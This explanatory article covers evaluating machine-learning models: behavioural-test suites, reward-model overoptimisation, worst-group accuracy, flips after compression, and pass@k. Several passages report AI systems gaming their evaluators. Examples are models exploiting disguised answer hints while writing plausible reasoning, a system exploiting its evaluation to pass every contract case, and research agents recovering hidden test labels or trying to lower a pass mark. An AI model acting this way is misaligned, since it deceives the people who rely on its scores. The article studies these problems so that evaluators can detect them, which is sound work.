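A developer who already has a suite of behavioural tests can get an independent score by training on part of the suite and testing on the rest. Luz de Araujo and Roth, whose sentiment classifier lost 41 correct answers after training on such a suite, built a procedure called BELUGA to do this systematically.

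A suite has three levels. Each test case belongs to a functionality, such as the rule that the negation of a positive statement should be negative, and related functionalities form a class, such as negation. There are also three types of test. Some have a correct label, some require the answer to stay the same after a change, and some require it to move in a known direction. An example of the third type is that adding "very" to a sentence must not make the model less confident.

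BELUGA removes one functionality from the suite, trains the model on the others and measures the pass rate on the one it removed. It repeats this until every functionality has been left out once, then averages the pass rates. It does the same with whole classes and with whole test types. For comparison, it also trains on every functionality and tests on fresh cases of the same kinds.

The average pass rate goes into a harmonic mean with the score on the clean set:

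*combined score = 2 × pass rate × clean-set score ÷ (pass rate + clean-set score)*

The harmonic mean of two scores is never more than twice the lower one, so a model can't make up for a very low score on one metric with a high score on the other.

Luz de Araujo and Roth tried this with BERT on sentiment, on paraphrase (deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same) and on reading comprehension (finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage). These are the clean-set scores, in per cent:

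| Task | Ordinary data only | Ordinary data, then suite only | Suite and ordinary data mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | 91.74 | 82.34 | 91.28 |
| Paraphrase (accuracy) | 91.28 | 89.36 | 91.87 |
| Reading comprehension (exact match) | 84.58 | 3.82 | 85.45 |

Training on the suite alone barely hurt paraphrase performance, but it severely damaged reading comprehension. On a test set of about 5,000 questions, the number of exact matches, meaning answers identical to a reference answer, fell from roughly 4,200 to about 190.

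The suite gave no warning of this. The combined score for reading comprehension on fresh tests of familiar kinds was 7.33, and the pass rate can be recovered from it. The task has two clean-set scores, exact match and a more lenient measure of shared words, so the first step is to find out which one went into the formula. When one input is tiny, the harmonic mean is just under twice that input. Other runs that collapsed had exact-match scores of 0.83 and 1.57 and combined scores of 1.65 and 3.09, which fits exact match. Rearranging the formula then gives

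*pass rate = 7.33 × 3.82 ÷ (2 × 3.82 − 7.33) = 28.0 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 90%*

The divisor is so small that, because of rounding, the true figure could be anywhere from 86% to 95%. Either way, a model that passed about nine in ten tests could answer only about one in 26 ordinary questions. A simple average of 90 and 4 would have been 47, a mediocre score that hides the collapse on ordinary questions.

Inspection showed that some of these models passed by returning the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing at all, whatever the question. This satisfies a test that only requires the same answer before and after a typo. The same models scored almost perfectly on tests with a correct label. They had learned to treat the two kinds of test differently, and they answered ordinary questions as if no correct answer were needed.

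In the experiment that left out all tests with correct labels, the sentiment classifier called almost every film review negative. The paraphrase model called 58.70% of ordinary question pairs different, close to the true share of 63.25%. Luz de Araujo and Roth think this is because the paraphrase model's directional tests also specified the right answer, so a model that always gave the same answer would have failed them.

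Mixing the ordinary training data back in prevented the collapse. Across the three tasks and eight training methods, the average clean-set score was 67.52 after training on the suite alone, 76.33 after training on the mixture from the start, and 87.98 after training on ordinary data first and then on the mixture. In reading comprehension, three of the eight methods kept exact match above 83% even after training on the suite alone, one of them by leaving most of the model's weights fixed.

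The left-out tests help show whether the suite taught the model anything general, which a healthy clean-set score doesn't show. The same inversion gives the reading comprehension model a pass rate of about 98% on familiar kinds of test after mixed training. Its pass rate on functionalities left out of training was about 54%, compared with about 56% before any training on the suite, so it got no better at the kinds of test it hadn't seen.

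The paraphrase results were similar. Training on the suite alone raised the combined score from 74.70 to 93.29 for functionalities the model had seen, but only to 75.75 for classes it had not, so an apparent gain of almost 19 points shrank to about one. Sentiment improved more, with the combined score on unseen classes rising eight points to 80.95. Training on tests can therefore teach something that carries over, but only the left-out tests can measure how much.

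A low score on a left-out functionality also needs careful interpretation. One paraphrase test contains pairs like "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", which mean the same thing. Another contains pairs like "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?", which have the same form but different meanings. A model trained on one test and evaluated on the other may get every case wrong because it has learned that pairs of this form always have the same label. Leaving out the whole class of functionalities avoids this problem and can give a better score, even though the model has less to learn from. Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests for now and present BELUGA as a way to measure progress towards making it safe.

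### Tracking an independent judge during training

BELUGA gives a result at the end of training, but a developer optimising a chatbot against a reward model would rather know when to stop. A reward model is a scorer trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Finding the stopping point by judging quality independently at every step would take a great many people.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by using a large reward model in place of people. This 6-billion-parameter "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels and optimised a language model against the proxies. The gold model had no part in the optimisation, so its score at each stage was a held-out metric.

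They measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. This grows very slowly with *n*, so choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a distance of only about 3.2.

With best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

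*gold score = d × (a − b × d)*

where *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. Take *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1 for easy arithmetic. The slope of the curve is 0.8 − 0.2*d*, which reaches zero at *d* = 4, where the gold score peaks at 1.6. At *d* = 8 the gold score is back to zero. Gao and colleagues set the original model's average score to zero, so at that point all the optimisation has achieved nothing, and going further makes the model worse than it was at the start. Whatever the coefficients, this curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak.

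For reinforcement learning, in which training rewards the model for high-scoring answers, the curve was

*gold score = d × (a − b × log d)*

It declines more gently, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. A developer can't use one method's curve to set a limit for the other, because reinforcement learning covers far more distance for the same gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. It then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which was a good test of the formula. The proxy scores kept climbing roughly in proportion to distance, so a developer could not have located the true score's peak from them alone.

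If a proxy is true quality plus random noise, and both vary equally, selecting for a high score partly selects for lucky noise, so on average only half of any gain is real. The gap between the proxy score and true quality keeps widening, but quality still rises. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain a fall in quality. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. A widening gap is therefore normal while the independent score is still rising, but becomes a concern when that score starts to fall.

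Two common precautions had limited benefits. Adding a penalty for distance worked much like stopping early and gave no better quality at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues suspect that this depends on the training settings. Collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy several times should help, but in their simplified calculation the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two would gain as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports such diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

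The gold judge was a model, so these curves can't show the harm where its preferences differ from what people want. The experiments used models from the GPT-3 family. Gao and colleagues doubted that these models could deliberately manipulate a scorer, and warned against extending the curves to models that can.

### The pattern in newer systems

Later researchers have found the same divergence with other kinds of scorer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions using a rubric, a checklist against which a judge marks each answer. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of questions unlike those in training, the independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while the proxy had risen to 72%. The gap between the two grew from 29 points at the peak to 44, so anyone who stopped training when it reached 25 points would have stopped too soon. In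 a similar run on science questions, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an earlier and steeper decline in a model trained on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while the number of correct answers on 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 37 to 28. The drop from 42 to 37 could easily be chance, but chance can't explain the final comparison on a larger set of 320 questions, where the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly and only four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

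Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the independent measure.

A proxy that checks answers against a key can also fail to reveal gaming. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, trained models on mathematics problems in which the correct answer was disguised as a problem number. Accuracy in training climbed steeply while accuracy on the test set stagnated or fluctuated. A test set with the same disguised answers would not have revealed this gap. To find out which answers came from the hint, they replaced it with a wrong one. If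 a model was right with the true hint and wrong with the false one, it had not solved the problem. The models often wrote plausible working anyway, so reading their reasoning was a poor substitute for this check.

Sometimes the held-out metric does not decline. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found no fall in the gold score when choosing the best of up to 256 candidates. A pilot with reinforcement learning also showed no clear over-optimisation at first, and the run length was eventually set at 600 steps. By Gao and colleagues' formula, the best of 256 is a distance of only 2.1. Mild optimisation against a decent proxy may do no harm, but finding no decline at that distance does not rule one out in a longer run.

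How far is safe depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for this and test it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The achievable gain grows roughly as

*√ min(log M, K)*

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. When *K* is smaller than log *M*, the developer is leaving improvement unused. When it is larger, the comparisons hold no more information to exploit, and further optimisation risks making things worse. The safe limit therefore grows very slowly with data. Ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 to it, whether the developer starts with 3,000 or 300,000. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It gives the rate at which the limit grows but not the exact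 limit for a particular system, so it can tell a developer roughly when to start checking and can't take the place of the check.

Accuracy on a validation set can mislead, so choosing a more accurate proxy may not replace holding metrics out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that reward models that reason before they judge beat those that answer at once on validation tasks, but that the advantage shrinks and often reverses once a system trains against them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) suggests a reason. The proxy needs to tell good answers from excellent ones, because an optimiser ends up in that range. A validation set of mostly ordinary answers hardly tests this ability.

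### Stress-testing the evaluator

An evaluator can look for a proxy's weaknesses before an optimiser finds them. One way is to test the judge as in the name swap, by changing something that has no bearing on quality and checking whether the score moves. The simplest version swaps the order of two answers. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* found that one of its judges gave the first answer an average probability of 0.59 of being better and another gave it 0.52, where a judge unaffected by order would average 0.50. Another version, suggested by Wahi's production system, is to rewrite poor explanations in the judge's own vocabulary and count how many then pass.

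Wahi describes a second approach, which is to include test cases whose reference answers are deliberately wrong. A system that does the task properly will fail these cases, so one that passes has probably seen the hidden answers. Wahi treats a pass as a reason to investigate, since it might be a coincidence or a bug. Wahi also keeps these cases out of the main quality score, where they would reward the wrong behaviour. The check could miss a system that cheats on only some cases.

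Suspiciously good results deserve the same attention. On a suite of 47 contract-analysis cases, Wahi's system passed 68.1% without exploiting the evaluation and 100% once it did.

A model may be able to predict weaknesses in its evaluator that the stress tests miss, even after it has stopped exploiting that evaluator. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gave models a programming task and a proposed solution, then asked whether the solution was correct and whether an incomplete set of tests would accept it anyway. Training on human feedback was associated with a stronger ability to answer the second question, even where it had partly suppressed open cheating.

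### Shared flaws and wear

A held-out metric can have the same flaw as the proxy. Wahi separates two easily confused kinds of independence. New test questions marked by the same judge will show whether a system has memorised the old ones, but if the judge gives long answers higher marks, it will still do so. Having a different judge mark the old questions will expose tricks that worked only on the first judge, but not memorised answers. An evaluator should change both if resources allow.

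Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because they may all favour length or familiar phrasing. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* was more careful than most papers. It repeated its main comparisons with each of two gold reward models and with a language model as judge, and checked agreement across models from five families. The results went in the same direction each time, so a quirk of one model is an unlikely explanation, but all five families could still share a preference learned from similar data. For programming tasks, the usual held-out metric is a set of extra unit tests kept from the agent. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that these tests added very little to detection by a language model judge.

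Even a sound metric becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose a company has 20 versions of its sentiment classifier, all with a true accuracy of 92%, and tests them on 436 held-out sentences. Chance moves each score by about 1.3 points in either direction. If it affected each version independently, the best of the 20 would score about 94.4% on average, and the best of 1,000 would score about 96%. Versions of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller, but the company would still be choosing partly on luck and reporting an inflated score as progress. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) calls this the overfitting tax. The more candidates a search ranks, the more likely it is that the top candidate's score is too high.

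Automated research agents can wear out a held-out metric faster by extracting the hidden answers. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* describes agents that submit both possible labels for a held-out example and compare the scores to find the right one. With unlimited exact scores, the agents could reconstruct the test labels without being shown them.

Raising the pass mark as the number of attempts grows can offset the greater chance of a lucky pass. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) studies agents that search for strategies under a correction of this kind from finance. An agent that can see how the pass mark is calculated can try to lower it as well as raise its own score. The paper derives this exploit mathematically and did not observe an agent using it unprompted, but it tests how readily agents learn the exploit and how well a hardened pass mark prevents it.

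The safest arrangement is to keep two held-out sets. Developers can use one for monitoring, but each decision based on it makes it less independent, including each decision to reject a version at a release gate until one passes. The other stays untouched until the end. Wahi recommends such a final set wherever the monitoring data have become part of development, and also recommends that the person or agent proposing changes to the system see as little of the held-out results as possible. Even an overall average leaks information if it is used often enough to choose which version to keep.

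## Breaking the average into groups and individual cases

Even a test set that nobody has touched can hide damage if the evaluator reports only its average. Suppose a company updates its sentiment classifier. Accuracy on 95% of the test reviews rises by 0.6 points, and accuracy on the other 5% falls by 10. The overall change is the sum of the group changes, each weighted by the group's share of the test set:

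*overall change = share of group 1 × change in group 1 + share of group 2 × change in group 2 + …*

The average changes by 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.57 − 0.50 = 0.07 points, so the company would report a tiny improvement. Smaller groups can lose even more without anyone noticing. A group that makes up 1% of the reviews could lose 59 points before it cancelled out a gain of 0.6 points everywhere else.

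These numbers alone don't show whether the classifier is gaming the metric. Perhaps the 5% are reviews in dialect, and the classifier has become better at standard English but worse at dialect. That would be an ordinary trade-off, though possibly an unacceptable one. Or perhaps 95% of the reviews mention a star rating, and the classifier has learned to read the rating and ignore the rest of the review. It would then be scoring well in a way the company didn't intend. The company could test this by deleting the ratings and checking whether the gain disappears.

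### Worst-group accuracy

If the company knows which group each review belongs to, it can report the worst-group accuracy alongside the average. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the two can differ. One of its test sets, Waterbirds, contains pictures of land birds and water birds, and 95% of the birds appear against a matching background. An ordinary image classifier labelled 97.3% of the pictures correctly, but only 63.3% in its worst combination of bird and background. Another classifier judged whether people were blond in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. It was right 95.7% of the time overall, but only 40.3% of the time in the worst group. Only 6% of the blond faces were male, and the classifier did badly on them.

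Sohoni and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model may do badly on a group. The group's members may resemble the other class so closely that no model would classify them well. Or they may be so rare in the training data that errors on them barely affect the average accuracy the model is trained to maximize.

Retraining can help to show whether a model fails on a group because the group is hard to classify or because the model relies on a shortcut. When Sohoni and colleagues used the true group labels to train for the worst group instead of the average, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 40.3% to 89.3%, and overall accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.8%. The worst group, blond men, was therefore not too hard to classify. The first model had met its objective, average accuracy, partly by relying on who is usually blond, which comes close to specification gaming. Choosing between the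 two models means trading overall accuracy against worst-group accuracy, and people might want either.

### Groups that nobody labelled

The group a model fails on often has no label, a problem known as hidden stratification. Sohoni and colleagues describe a model that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and did much worse on patients without a chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so these were the patients who most needed the diagnosis. The labels recorded only whether a lung had collapsed, so breaking the results down by label would not have revealed the problem.

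Sohoni and colleagues built a method called GEORGE that looks for such groups in a classifier's internal features, the numbers it computes from an image just before classifying it. The classifier's decision depends on these features, so if two groups had identical features, it would classify them identically. If its accuracy differs between two groups, their features must therefore differ at least somewhat, and an algorithm may be able to separate them.

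1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labels that exist, such as "benign" and "malignant".
2. Record its internal features for every image and compress them to a few dimensions.
3. Within each class, sort the images into clusters with similar features. GEORGE chooses the number of clusters automatically, then looks for small clusters it may have missed, because rare groups often form small ones.
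4. Assign the test images to these clusters, compute the score for each cluster and report the lowest.

The last step gives an estimate of the worst-group score. Sohoni and colleagues knew the true groups in their test sets, so they could check it. These are the results for ordinary classifiers:

| Test set | Overall | Worst cluster | True worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (accuracy) | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
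| CelebA (accuracy) | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Skin lesions (AUROC) | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.922 or 0.875 |

AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random benign one. The skin images have two worst-group AUROCs because the worst group can be defined in two ways. Nearly half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to recognise. Without those images, the AUROC is 0.922. Among the lesions that doctors could diagnose only with a biopsy, it is 0.875. The existing group labels recorded only the patch, but in 70% of runs GEORGE found a separate cluster made up mostly of the biopsied lesions.

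The patch is a shortcut that inflates the overall score, while the biopsied lesions are difficult for doctors too. Training with the true group labels raised neither figure by more than 0.001, so the model plausibly scores worse on the biopsied lesions because they are inherently difficult. Even so, a hospital that set the alarm threshold from the overall results would miss more cancers among the difficult lesions than it intended.

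On Waterbirds and CelebA, the worst cluster scored much better than the true worst group because the clusters were mixed. The cluster that best matched CelebA's blond men contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of it. A low cluster score is good evidence of a hidden problem, but it may understate how bad it is. When Sohoni and colleagues used features from a large pretrained image model instead, blond men's share of the cluster rose to 93% and the cluster score fell to 33.9%, much closer to the true 40.3%. The same features worked less well on the other test sets.

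GEORGE can also retrain the classifier to do better on its worst cluster. On Waterbirds this raised the true worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%, but the worst-cluster score rose only from 76.8% to 78.3%. An evaluator who saw only the clusters would have missed most of the improvement. The retraining also used the clusters for optimisation, so their score was no longer a held-out metric.

### Comparing two versions case by case

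An evaluator who has an old version of a system can do without groups and compare the two versions on each test case. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The reverse is a positive flip. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases, and

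*change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate*

The change in accuracy is only the difference between the number of answers that flipped from wrong to right and the number that flipped from right to wrong. If accuracy doesn't change, there may have been no flips at all, or hundreds in each direction.

Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both labelled 78.3% of the images correctly, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of them. If half of those disagreements are images that the first copy labels correctly and the second mislabels, and the other half are the reverse, replacing the first copy with the second would introduce new errors on about 5.2% of the images. Users whose photos were newly mislabelled would see the update as a step backwards, even though nobody had gamed the metric and neither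 copy was more accurate overall.

A raw count of flips is therefore weak evidence of gaming, and the evaluator needs a baseline. One option is the rate expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated, which is the old version's accuracy times the new version's error rate. In another of Yan and colleagues' pairs, the error rates were 30.24% for the old model and 30.29% for the retrained one. Unrelated errors would give a negative flip rate of 0.698 × 0.303, or 21.1%. The actual rate was 6.44%, so the two models mostly failed on the same images.

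Developers can reduce negative flips without giving up much accuracy. Yan and colleagues trained the new model to imitate the old one, most strongly on images the old one had got right. Negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. But a developer can also get a negative flip rate of zero by shipping the old model again. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), researchers now also use the negative flip rate for language model updates and for training on human preferences.

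### Compressed models

Compression is a good way to see what accuracy misses, because the compressed model can always be compared with the original. Developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run. They can prune it, which removes some of its weights, or quantise it, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Then they usually check that it is still accurate.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, broke that number down by class on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 models at each level of pruning and tested whether the accuracy of each class had changed differently from the overall accuracy.

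| Compression | Accuracy | Classes that changed significantly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit arithmetic throughout | 76.46% | 119 |
| Half the weights removed | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 |

With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about 50 significant changes. The 58 classes in the second row are close to that number, but the 170 are well above it, even though accuracy had fallen by less than a point. Some classes gained relative to the average and others lost, and the losses were larger.

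Some of the changed answers were not new mistakes. Hooker and colleagues identified the images where pruning changed the models' most common answer. Even the unpruned models got only about 40% of these right. People who examined a sample found that the label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images, compared with 9% of other images, so some of them had no clear right answer.

A year later, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, examined which groups compression harms most. They removed 95% of the weights from a classifier that recognised blond hair in CelebA. Overall accuracy fell from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the rate at which the classifier wrongly labelled people blond rose by 49.54% for men and by 6.32% for everyone else. They present this as a sign that compression amplifies bias.

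Those are relative increases, and the gap between the groups is smaller in percentage points. The men's rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.39%, and the others' from 4.12% to about 4.38%. For the opposite error, failing to recognise blond hair, the men's rate rose by about 5 points and the others' by nearly 8. The harm was uneven, but which group fared worse depends on the type of error and on whether the increase is absolute or relative, so an evaluator should report the underlying rates. The training recipe also matters, and *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that longer training produced both higher accuracy and lower bias.

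Language models show the same pattern. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) applied six quantisation schemes and measured the results on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. One 8-bit scheme caused hardly any flips.

The errors nearly cancel out, even though a random change on a four-option question should spoil a right answer more often than it repairs a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Margins tend to be smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more often. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones on a broad knowledge test.

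Suppose such a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. It then gets 30 of those wrong and changes its answers to 53 of the questions it had missed. If a third of those 53 changes are to the right option, the model gains 18 correct answers, for a net loss of 12, and its accuracy drops by 1.2 points. Dutta and colleagues found that the share is usually higher than a third, because the options are not equally likely. If 30 of the changes are to the right option, accuracy stays the same even though 60 answers have flipped between right and wrong.

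Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy may be enough if a model's actual job closely resembles the benchmark. But flips were a warning sign for other uses, such as open-ended conversation, where GPT-4 judged compressed models with many flips to be significantly worse.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much two models with equal accuracy can differ in which questions they get right. If both models have accuracy *a*, the share of questions that both get right lies between 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and *a*. For two models with 60% accuracy, that share can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

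However, they read too much into their results. They conclude that 31.8% of the decisions flipped in their best case, because the original and compressed models were both right on 68.2% of the questions. But that 31.8% includes the questions both models got wrong. In another of their examples, a model had 52% accuracy before and after compression, but both versions were right on only 29.4% of the questions. The test has two options per question, and two models that guessed independently with that accuracy would both be right on 27% of them. The original model was barely better than a coin toss, so it had little ability for compression to damage.

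Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compare individual cases and also break the results down by group. They tested 50 quantised models on 13 sets of questions about social bias. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score showed no significant change. That figure comes from open-ended conversations in which another model judged the responses. On two multiple-choice sets, the figure was 13% to 14%.

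The effects on particular groups were larger than the overall scores suggested. One compressed model gave 14.1% fewer biased responses about short people, and another gave 18.6% more about men. Hua and colleagues' detailed results show that these figures come from different models, although the paper presents them as a spread within a single model. Within one model, the changes were −10.3% and +7% when averaged over the compression methods. Compression to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

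Most of these flips look like noise in close decisions. Hua and colleagues found that responses flipped 10% to 20% of the time when the original model was very unsure, and usually less than 2% of the time when it was confident. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which confidence fell mostly in cases where the original model already had little. Flips are more worrying if they affect confident answers, or if they all go the same way within one group. Even then, compression alone would not be specification overfitting as Roth and colleagues define it, because no specification metric has improved. Gaming becomes possible when a developer tries many compression settings and keeps the one with the best benchmark score.

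Some flips would occur without any compression, because restarting the system, switching the software that runs it or grouping the inputs differently can also cause them. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a method by Blagojevich and Sunderland that treats the flips from these changes as a noise floor and counts only the flips above it.

Counting flips requires running both models on the same cases. If a developer has published only statistics, total variation is a better guide to the flip rate than the more common KL divergence. For one prediction, total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. If the original model gives two words 60% and 40%, and the compressed one gives them 50% each, the total variation is 0.1. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 802 altered copies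 of 19 models. The share of positions where the most likely next token (a word or part of one) changed was typically about 1.05 times the average total variation. When two compressed models came from different reports and their flip rates differed by at least 10%, ranking them by KL divergence gave the wrong order in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation. Neither statistic shows whether the changed words made the answers worse.

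### One attempt or many

The choice of summary statistic can reverse a conclusion even when the test set and the answers stay the same. Since 2025, researchers have argued about such a case involving language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. The more general pass@k is the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a given problem each time, then for that problem

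*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

and the overall score is the average over all problems. Evaluators don't know *p*, so they collect *n* answers to each problem, count the *c* correct ones and compute the chance that a random selection of *k* answers contains at least one of them:

*estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. With two correct answers out of ten, the estimate for five attempts is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

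Suppose a base model, the version before reinforcement learning, has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it has a 90% chance on five of them and no chance on the other five, so its pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. But with seven attempts per problem, the base model solves 52% of the problems on average and the trained model solves 50%. With 64 attempts, the base model solves nearly all of them, while the trained model still solves 50%.

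Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models scored higher when *k* was small, but their base models overtook them when *k* was large. With a 32-billion-parameter model and 128 attempts, the base version scored about 9 points higher on Minerva, a set of mathematics problems. In the researchers' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They concluded that the training made models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, but did not teach them to solve new problems.

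A base model with hundreds of attempts might guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On problems from a harder competition, the base model had one for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead.

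Later work suggests the finding is weaker and more specific. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compared base and trained models on six benchmarks. Training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 37.7% to 54.6% but left its pass@64 at 77.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 13 points on pass@1 and less than one point on pass@64. Neither base model had overtaken its trained version by 64 attempts.

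In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) points out that two curves may cross on a graph by chance. Yang required statistical evidence both that the trained model leads at some small *k* and that it trails at some larger one. Of nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had studied, only one met this standard, and it did so narrowly and no longer met it after correction for the number of comparisons. However, many of these tests had little power, and one had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size Yang estimated.

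Whether the curves crossed depended on the limit on answer length. Base models tend to ramble, and evaluators count a cut-off answer as wrong. Yang tested one pair of models on the same 1,000 problems with three limits. At 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 31% of the base model's answers and 12% of the trained model's, and the curves did not cross. At 16,000 they crossed, but not convincingly. At 32,000 the crossing was statistically sound.

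Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters gained 8 and 11 points at one attempt and lost about 2 points at 128 attempts. The two with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. So the crossing is real in some models, but it is small. Yang also trained several models from one base and tested them with up to 4,096 attempts. All four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, while one trained to imitate worked solutions stayed ahead throughout.

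The base model solved two of the competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, one of the trained models solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. The hard problems became easier on average, and the whole loss at large *k* came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model could sometimes solve but on which the trained model had settled on a single wrong answer.

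This is better described as a side effect than as gaming, because repeating the wrong answers earned no reward. The trained model is better for someone who asks once and takes the answer, but someone with a reliable way to check answers, such as a proof checker, can use many attempts and may prefer the base model.

Whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve new problems is a separate question. Yang mentions earlier replies that blamed the choice of metric or too little training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Yue and Yang tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results don't set a limit for the largest current systems.

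### The cost of smaller groups

Breaking up the average makes each number less reliable. The standard error of an accuracy, roughly its typical chance deviation, is

*√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of cases)*

In a test set of 436 sentences, a group that makes up 5% has about 22. If the true accuracy is 90%, the standard error is 6.4 points. The 10-point loss from the beginning of this section would amount to about two sentences, which could easily be due to chance. To bring the standard error down to 2 points, the company would need 225 sentences from that group, which means a test set of 4,500 if the proportions stay the same.

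Worst-group accuracy can also be misleadingly low, because the lowest of many noisy scores is likely to be low partly by chance. Suppose the company divides its sentences into 20 groups of 22, and the classifier is exactly 90% accurate on all of them. The worst group would still score about 77% on average. Sohoni and colleagues warn of the same effect in GEORGE, where too many clusters make the worst score unstable and too pessimistic. An evaluator should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results, publish the size of each, and check an alarming score on new cases from the same group.

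Collecting more cases from only the rare groups is often the cheapest remedy. The evaluator can still compute the overall average by weighting each group by its real share. Sohoni and colleagues used the Waterbirds validation images to choose between stages of training. At first they weighted these images so that rare combinations counted as little as in the training data. Without the weights, the rare combinations counted for more, and the worst-cluster score became a better guide. Choosing the model by that score raised its true worst-group accuracy from 76.2% to 83.3%.

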